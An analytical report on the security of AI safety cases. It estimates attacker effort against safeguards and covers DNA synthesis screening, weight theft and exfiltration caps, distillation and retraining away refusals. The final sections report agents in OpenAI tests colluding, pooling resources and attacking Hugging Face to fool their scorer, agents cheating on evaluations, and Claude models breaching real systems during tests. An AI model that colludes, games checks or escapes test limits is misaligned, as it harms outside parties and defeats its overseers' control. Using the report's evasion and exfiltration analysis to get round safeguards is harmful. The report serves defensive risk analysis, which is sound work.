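Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number he would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he needs to evade the safeguards for all r requests. Suppose he needs 100 answers and would make 10 requests a week without safeguards, so that he would finish in 10 weeks. If evading the safeguards takes 3.2 hours per request, it adds 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks. His chance of success after 18 weeks is then the same as it would have been after 10 weeks without safeguards.

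### A toy example

The figures in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack. Of these, 60% give up after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 and 10% after 26. The project takes 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant and 30 weeks without any assistant, so nobody would finish it alone. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The developer's threshold is $20 million a year.

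| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who persist long enough | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 0% | $0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 40% | $40 million |
| Assistant with safeguards that add 8 weeks | 18 | 10% | $10 million |
| The same assistant after someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 10 | 40% | $40 million |

The safeguards bring the expected harm below the threshold because 30% of the attackers would work for 10 weeks but not for 18. A delay of one week would have achieved nothing, since they would still finish in 11 weeks. Once the delay exceeds two weeks, lengthening it doesn't help until it exceeds 16 weeks, when the last 10% also give up. The value of a stronger safeguard therefore depends on how long attackers are willing to work.

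A red team can measure the 8 weeks, but experts have to estimate the percentages, and they have little evidence about how long attackers would persist because few people have ever attempted such an attack. If 30% of attackers would persist for 26 weeks and only 10% would stop at 12, the same safeguards would leave an expected harm of $30 million, and the developer should not release the assistant. She could not learn this from the red team's results. She is relying on an assumed limit, as the officers at Khobar Towers did, although she can at least test how much her conclusion depends on it.

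### How long the developer has to respond

A published jailbreak removes the 8 weeks at once, but the harm takes longer to appear. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices start their projects at random times and someone then releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. A novice who is halfway through keeps his progress and continues as if he had an unguarded model. With their example figures, the expected harm crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak's release.

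The developer in the safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of finding the problem, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. On these figures, she would have about two months to notice the jailbreak. She would probably learn of a public jailbreak in that time but might miss a secret one, though fewer people could use it.

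The three months come from the length of the project, since the safeguards no longer contribute anything. They also depend on the assumption that the attacker benefits from only a fixed number of answers per day. If he could collect all the answers he needed in the first week, a repair in the fourth week would be too late. The assumption is reasonable if most of his questions are about what went wrong in the laboratory the day before, because he can't ask those in advance. It is much weaker for a project he can plan completely at his desk.

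Some harms would happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave such cases as an open problem. If a project took three days instead of ten weeks, an attacker could finish ten of them within the month the developer allows herself. A cyberattack could be that quick, so a safety case that works for biological weapons may not work for hacking.

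They also call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic figures throughout, but figures that are too pessimistic will cause false alarms, and people may stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Attackers the safety case leaves out

The safety case covers only novices, so the developer needs separate evidence that the assistant does not significantly help anyone else. The nuclear design basis threat also excludes some attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left out attacks by aircraft because it expected other agencies to deal with them, whereas the AI developer leaves out experts because she believes they would gain little from the assistant. This becomes harder to believe as models improve.

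AI companies have had similar attackers in mind. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

Safeguards that hold back individuals working alone may do little against an organised group. The equation for p_post adds the time spent on jailbreaks to the time spent on everything else, because one person has to do both. A group could assign the jailbreaks to one member while the others worked in the laboratory, so it might lose no time. It could also have far more than $30,000. The developer would need a different distribution of effort for such attackers, and probably a different kind of protection.

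### Whether AI models help novices in the laboratory

In the toy example, the unguarded assistant shortens the project from 30 weeks to 10. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether real models help novices that much. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

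The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received training only in safety and some general skills in using AI, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so participants did not have to spend time getting past them. The trial compared something close to the safety case's p_pre with its p_none after eight weeks.

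Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group had the advantage. To use more of the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it.

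The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They found signs that the models helped with parts of the work. More people in the group with AI models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without them.

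The trial removed obstacles that a real novice would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. So the low completion rates are good evidence that making a virus is hard for beginners even under favourable conditions.

The trial's results are weaker evidence about what AI models can contribute. The models dated from mid-2025, and one of the researchers, Joe Torres, told Hindustan Times that they often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that both bad advice and a lack of practical skill had held them back. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new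 trial might find more uplift.

Written tests suggest a larger effect than the trial found. On a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices with AI models scored 28% and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The trial shows that such scores don't translate directly into success in the laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

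A novice's lack of skill limits what he can do, but nobody enforces that limit, and each better model may weaken it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A developer who relies on the 2025 trial in a safety case for a much better model assumes that the limit has not changed.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Even a well-instructed novice needs materials, which the trial supplied. One is DNA, which laboratories commonly order from companies that make it to order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen these requests. They compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

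Screening limits access without depending on any AI company. Someone who has jailbroken every model still has to get an order past the supplier. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories warned that the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons may erode. AI companies have an interest in having part of the protection sit outside their products, but their reasoning is sound, because limits on materials matter more as limits on knowledge weaken.

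Voluntary screening has the same weakness as hosted AI models. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and Gammack points out that a company that skips the expense may win the order. He has a commercial reason to want his competitors to bear the same costs, but this also makes his account of the incentive credible. He also warns that AI can help people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases most current screening systems rely on.

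#### What the law requires

American rules cover only some buyers. A 2024 federal framework required recipients of government funding for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards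 and test screening systems by trying to get past them. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

Those penalties don't affect someone without federal funding, and the novice in the safety case would have none. Private buyers may still order from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore wants Congress to cover every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules, but neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had passed by mid-November 2026.

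California's governor signed a state law on gene synthesis on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). According to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the May version of the bill banned suppliers from selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, which the White House has since replaced. The maximum penalty in that version was $1,000, which would hardly deter a company from accepting a large order.

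An attacker can also order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Large exporters are more likely to do this than a small company that sells only at home.

#### How much screening could add

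Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough calculation, if exactly 80% screened and each of those had a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous order, an order sent to a supplier at random would get through 28% of the time. They also want suppliers and governments to keep attackers from finding out which companies might let an order through, since an attacker who knew would not choose at random.

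In the toy example, a 28% chance of getting the DNA would reduce the expected harm after a universal jailbreak from $40 million to about $11 million. The developer would stay below her $20 million threshold even though her own safeguards had failed completely. The calculation assumes that the assistant does not also help the attacker get past the screening.

It also assumes that he tries only once. If he could send the same order to another supplier after each refusal, his chance of success would rise to 48% with two tries and 63% with three, and the expected harm would reach $25 million. To prevent this, someone would have to act on the first refusal. The new federal policy requires screening systems to report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, who would have to find him before a less careful supplier filled the order.

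## Stolen, copied and openly released model weights

A developer can refuse requests, close accounts and fix weaknesses only while people use the model through the developer's service. People who have the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can do none of this. They can steal the weights or, if the developer has published them, download them. An attacker can also train a model on the service's answers, which produces an imitation instead of a copy.

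### How long a theft takes

Weight theft is the closest match in AI to the vehicle bomb, because an intruder has to move a very large file through a network link with limited capacity. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, calls weights uniquely defensible because they run to terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Nobody can memorise a file that large or pass it on in conversation.

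Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (eight bits), so its weights take up 1,000 GB. An intruder who has taken over the server but can send out only 10 GB a day, a little under 1 megabit per second, needs 100 days to copy them. If he reduces each parameter to four bits, he needs 50 days. If he also finds ten channels that each carry 10 GB a day, he needs 5.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Time through one channel | Time through ten channels |
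|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 10 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 50 days | 5 days |
| 1 | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 30 hours |

The last row is fairly plausible. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. In their model of a theft, this cuts the time needed from months to days. Their main tests used small models, so the figure for the largest ones is uncertain. A defender should still plan for the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief, rather than the size of her own file.

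The defender's capacity is the size of that smallest useful copy. The attacker's limit is the outgoing data rate multiplied by the time he has before someone stops him, so slowing him down makes every other defence more effective. If the defender has a 2% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 100 days goes unnoticed about 13% of the time, compared with 90% for one who needs 5 days.

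If the daily cap on data transfers is low enough, the defender hardly needs to detect the attacker. At 100 MB a day, stealing the full file would take 27 years, and even the smallest version in the table would take more than three. The model would probably be out of date by then.

These figures assume that the cap covers everything that leaves the building. If it applies to each channel separately, the thief can add channels. Equipment that the thief can't reconfigure has to enforce the cap, because an intruder who controls the server also controls any limit set in its software. Every copy of the weights has to be behind the cap, including backups and copies on researchers' machines. Nobody must be able to carry the weights out by hand either, since a pocket-sized drive holds as much as the link carries in 100 days.

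### How much data a service has to send

A developer can't set the cap below the amount of data her customers need. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, at about 3 kilobytes a page, the service sends out 3,000 GB a day, three times the size of the example model. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in eight hours, but he would have to hide the data among ordinary answers, which would slow him down. A computer used only for research can run with a far lower cap.

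This may explain why experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data when RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 of them for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate users. Others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right if they had different systems in mind.

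Shorter answers would let a public service lower its cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed the result, which took up about 3% of the original space. At that rate, the service in the example would need 90 GB a day, and a thief who used all of it would take 11 days to steal the full file. But customers would receive a rewritten answer and need a small model of their own to unpack it.

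Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem, asks a larger model ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer. On easier tests, it then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong but that a stronger model could solve. But the small model could make much of this gain without the larger model's help. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of those it had first got wrong with the larger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

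Another approach is to make it harder to hide stolen data in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

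| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
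| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider belongs to the third class although he has far less money than a syndicate, because he already has access.

The first two levels consist mostly of standard good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication. At SL3 the developer sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the output rate, because RAND no longer trusts software to protect critical points against a state. At SL5 the weights sit behind eight independent layers of security and stay on a completely isolated network, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national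 security agencies.

Like a design basis threat, the classes assume limits on attackers' resources, but a syndicate could still spend $2 million. The classes are useful because a developer who claims SL3 has specified which attackers she expects to stop.

The budgets can make a state look weaker than it is. RAND points out that analysts often estimate the cost of developing an attack from nothing, but a state agency has usually paid for its tools already and can use them on many targets. A software flaw that would cost a newcomer $500,000 may cost such an agency almost nothing extra. The ratings also describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, so a developer who faces many operations is in more danger than they suggest.

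The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A developer that says it has reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore relying on a standard that experts dispute.

### What developers have put in place

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, for its most capable models. It has more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic says these limits are less common than the other controls. The standard is mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

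That month the company also narrowed the standard's scope. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic now excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider under a state's control. The American rule for nuclear plants, by contrast, requires operators to prepare for attackers who have an employee's active help. Requiring two people to approve access makes theft harder for an employee acting alone, but the standard does not require protection against a sophisticated one.

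When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it judged that the standard had proved feasible. This is evidence that a large developer can work under such controls, but much weaker evidence of how long they would delay a thief.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of what SL5, the highest security level, might require. It comes from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft places the weights in enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that each sit in a single building and run only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief can't get the weights out in any useful time.

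The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results that legitimately have to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest ways to meet this condition, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Their main example is also favourable, because a company that uses its best model mostly for its own research has less to send to customers.

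The cap would also hinder the company. Developers may want to train one model in several data centres at once, which means moving huge amounts of data between them. Under the draft, anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks, which may make such training impractical. The disks would also need guards. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft is a plan for facilities that take years to build, so it isn't yet evidence that the design works.

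#### Ideas are too small for the cap to stop

No limit on outgoing data protects the methods used to train a model. At 10 GB a day, a page of text gets through in about 0.03 seconds, and an engineer can explain the main idea over dinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that experts worried most about people, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation. Better algorithms are worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

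A thief who steals only the ideas behind a model still has to pay to train one. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million. That cost would stop a criminal group but not a rival company or a state.

### Copying a model through its service

An attacker who can't reach the weights can try distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). A cap on outgoing data won't stop him, because a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to roughly 4 GB, less than half of one day's allowance in the theft example. The relevant limit is the number of questions he can ask.

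The developer can count questions only by account. If each account is allowed 1,000 questions a day, an attacker with one account needs almost three years to collect a million answers, but an attacker with 100 accounts (a Sybil attack) needs ten days.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence means little unless its designer says what the attacker can do. They describe him by two numbers and a list:

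- The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests he can send.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts he has. Good prompts are expensive to write in large numbers, so D may be much smaller than Q, and he can then ask the same question again when the first answer is poor.
- The interface profile, P, records what the service lets him send and see. Some services let a user write the opening words of the model's answer, and some reveal how probable the model considered each word.

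Everything the attacker does on his own computers counts as free, including cleaning up the answers and training the student. He pays for this work, but the provider can neither see nor restrict it, just as a website can't count password guesses once someone has copied its stored data. Treating local computing as free keeps the defender from relying on a limit she doesn't control.

The assumption matters in practice. Libon and colleagues examined a defence called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to people but make poor training material. Its designers had tested it against an attacker who asked each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trained on the unedited answers. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, the student's accuracy rose significantly.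 The attacker needed no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence.

This was one defence, tested on small models and school mathematics, so other defences may do better. The comparison is still a reason for caution, because the attack was not especially strong. Several developers already protect their models partly by restricting the interface. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of the model's answer, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

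Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published warnings about distillation in 2026. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent automated queries through third-party services that disguised where they came from. If so, DeepSeek was avoiding limits that depend on recognising a customer. The accusers have a commercial interest in stopping their rivals, and outsiders can't easily check the size of a campaign.

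A student model is usually worse than its teacher. Brown and colleagues note that earlier attempts to copy a model's abilities through queries typically fell well short of the original, although Libon and colleagues report strong results in mathematics and programming. The student learns mainly what the teacher's answers contain. If the teacher refuses questions about nerve agents, its answers won't teach the student to make them, unless the attacker first jailbreaks the teacher. A hosted model's safeguards therefore give some protection against dangerous imitations as well as direct misuse.

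### Weights that anyone can download

A developer who openly releases a model's weights gives up every limit on attackers that depends on her service. RAND notes that guarding particular copies then has no benefit. The same is true after a leak, and by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The user still needs computers to run the model. A model with 1,000 GB of weights needs 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, that costs $39 an hour, which will deter a curious teenager but not an organised group. Smaller models run on a single machine.

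Attackers who hold the weights can also change them. They can run the model without the filters that surround a hosted one, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Davies of AISI, who had spent two years attacking both hosted and open models, said his team needed between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to break the latest hosted models from different companies. He said there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can alter the weights, because they can remove any guardrail. Davies gave no times for open models, so the size of the gap is unclear, but hosted models are almost certainly harder to break.

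The developer also can't repair an open model after someone breaks it, as she could with a hosted one, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. An attacker can use methods that nobody had thought of when she tested the model, so her margin has to last as long as the model is worth misusing.

#### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining a model to stop refusing is easy because the knowledge is already in the weights. If the developer removes dangerous material before training, the attacker has to supply the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then attacked the models by training them on such text. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens.

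That sounds like a large budget, but the computing is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training in less than nine hours. At $3 an hour, the attacker would pay about $26, less than half the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search. The same training would cost just under $4,000 for a model with a trillion parameters, all of them used for every token.

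The attacker therefore has enough computing power, but he also needs the text. 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or 2,500 books of ordinary length. He has to find material on the right subject, remove what is wrong or useless, and know enough to train a model without damaging it. These are real obstacles for a novice working alone.

They are much weaker against attackers as a group. Once one skilled person has retrained the model, he can publish the new weights for everyone else to download, and the developer can't repair those copies. The 300 million tokens are the most that O'Brien and colleagues tried, not the point at which the protection fails. A patient attacker could use more text or choose it better.

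An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for instance with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best where that information is hard to find.

| Protection | What someone with the weights has to do | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Run it without them | The cost of computers |
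| Training to refuse | Retrain it to comply | A little skill and computing |
| Training data without the dangerous material | Teach it the material or put it in the prompt | Access to the material |

The third kind of protection is a real improvement for open models, because the limit lies outside the weights and retraining alone doesn't remove it. But it works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. For example, a model can be a good chemistry tutor without having read about nerve agents, but it can hardly be a good programmer without learning how programs fail, which an attacker also needs to know to break into a computer.

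## Attackers who use AI, and AI systems as attackers

A model that knows how programs fail can now carry out much of an attack itself, as well as advise the attacker. Developers have measured many of their safeguards in hours of skilled human work. An expert at AISI needed about seven hours to jailbreak one leading model, and red-teamers spent some 3,000 hours on an early version of Anthropic's filters. Needing that much work deters attackers because few people have the skill and their time is expensive, but both obstacles are smaller when software can do the work.

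In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human safety researchers $150 an hour, while an AI system doing similar research cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees. At those rates, seven hours of work costs $1,050 for a human or $28 for the AI system, and 3,000 hours costs $450,000 or $12,000. An attacker can also run many copies of an AI system at once. If the work divides evenly, 1,000 copies finish 3,000 hours of it in three hours, which leaves the developer little time to notice. The comparison assumes that an AI system needs as many hours as an expert, but it may need more or fail altogether. Still, AISI's automated jailbreaking attack shows that software can already do some of this work.

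Limits that don't depend on skilled thought change much less when attackers use AI. A burglar still needs 30 minutes with a tool to open the safe, and a truck can carry no more explosive than before.

The attacker also needs a model whose safeguards won't stop him, which may mean an open-weight one. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and it has since measured a smaller gap. The safeguards on closed models may therefore delay his access to the newest hacking abilities by only a few months.

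### How quickly the attacker's hours grow

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported how long a hacking task the leading models can complete on their own. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

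Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its tests could hardly settle this, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The estimate of 4.7 months is firmer, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

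Suppose a safeguard takes eight times as much work to defeat as an attacker can afford, and the amount he can afford doubles every 4.7 months. The margin lasts

4.7 × log₂ 8 = 14.1 months.

With a doubling time of 8 months, the margin would last two years. A hundredfold margin would last 31 months at the faster rate. This example uses a cyber trend for illustration. AISI measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, not the amount of labour an attacker can buy, and the work of jailbreaking a model or growing a virus may follow a different trend. Still, a developer who estimates attackers' effort for a safety case should also say when she will update the estimate.

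Results from December 2026 make a faster trend more likely. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow, which is weaker than evidence that it will continue.

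The simulated network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A team that noticed the intrusion within an hour would have had about four more hours to stop it.

### Whether cheap labour favours the defender

Defenders can buy the same labour. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten common failures of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried them out, while a separate program scored the results.

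The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours retraining an early version of a stronger one. That retraining closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

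The agents' best method beat the best human method on the seven failures for which human researchers proposed methods. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study also covered only failures that existing tests can measure. For jailbreaks, the agents trained against three fixed kinds of attack, so the results don't show how much longer a determined attacker would need to break the retrained model.

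That last question decides who gains from cheap labour. Suppose an attacker needs kDᵅ hours to defeat a protection on which the defender has spent D hours, where k and α are constants. If labour becomes g times as cheap and both sides spend the same money as before, her capacity rises by a factor of gᵅ and his limit by a factor of g. The ratio of capacity to limit is then

g^(α − 1)

times what it was. If labour becomes ten times as cheap, the ratio rises tenfold when α is 2, stays the same when α is 1, and falls by about two-thirds when α is 0.5. Cheap labour therefore favours the defender only if the attacker's cost rises more than in proportion to her work. The red-team results for AI safeguards don't reveal α, because they record how long the attacks took but not how much work went into the defences.

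The search for software flaws is a different case, because the defender can run out of flaws to find. Suppose a program has 20, and each takes an average of 1,000 hours of searching to find, with luck deciding exactly when. The defender searches first and repairs whatever she finds. The attacker then spends the same amount of money on his own search. If each side can afford H hours, his chance of finding at least one flaw is

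1 − [1 − e^(−H/1000) (1 − e^(−H/1000))]^20.

| Budget on each side | Attacker's chance at $150 an hour | Attacker's chance at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5% | 83% |
| $4,000 | 40% | 99.5% |
| $40,000 | 98% | 0.1% |

Cheaper labour helps the attacker when budgets are small, because the defender still misses most of the flaws and the attacker now has time to find one. It helps the defender when budgets are large, because the defender finds almost all of the flaws before the attacker starts. A large company might therefore become much safer while a small company that uses its own software becomes easier to break into.

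The defender's advantage depends on repairs that reach every user and create no new flaws. Some old equipment never gets repaired, so cheap labour helps only the people attacking it. Haigh advises organisations to take such systems offline and to deal with flaws in the rest within hours. Language models may not fit the example either, because attackers can combine jailbreaking techniques in too many ways for a developer to check one by one. However, one repair may block many of these combinations.

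### When the AI system is the attacker

Defenders also have to check the work of the AI systems they use. Anthropic found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from its automated researchers. An agent that cheats on a test is a mild case of an AI system working against its operator, but serious cases raise the same question of what limits the system.

An agent needs computers to run on, a network connection to reach other machines, permission to use them, and time. For most physical work it also needs human help. The operator grants most of these. She can give an agent one hour and no internet connection, but these limits work only if something enforces them.

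#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards. It intended the agents to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used a shared internal service to contact each other and exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them.

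OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents pooled work and computing power from separate tests. A limit on each run therefore did not limit the group's combined resources.

Pooling also led agents to try experiments that were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. An agent working alone had little reason to try these. In the group, some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left to run them, and every agent could use the results. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents also got in each other's way, and by 13 July they still had no general method of fooling the scorer.

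OpenAI's monitoring had detected related activity earlier. OpenAI says that after an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the shared service offline, repaired it and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI discovered the attack through an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, so its response came too late to protect Hugging Face.

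OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that human limits on attention, speed and resources will hold attackers back. It recommends several independent controls, so an attacker has to defeat all of them. Independence may be hard to achieve. In July, one internal service gave the agents both a place to exchange messages and a route to the internet, so two limits failed together.

#### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

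OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this. The models needed only basic, well-known techniques. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

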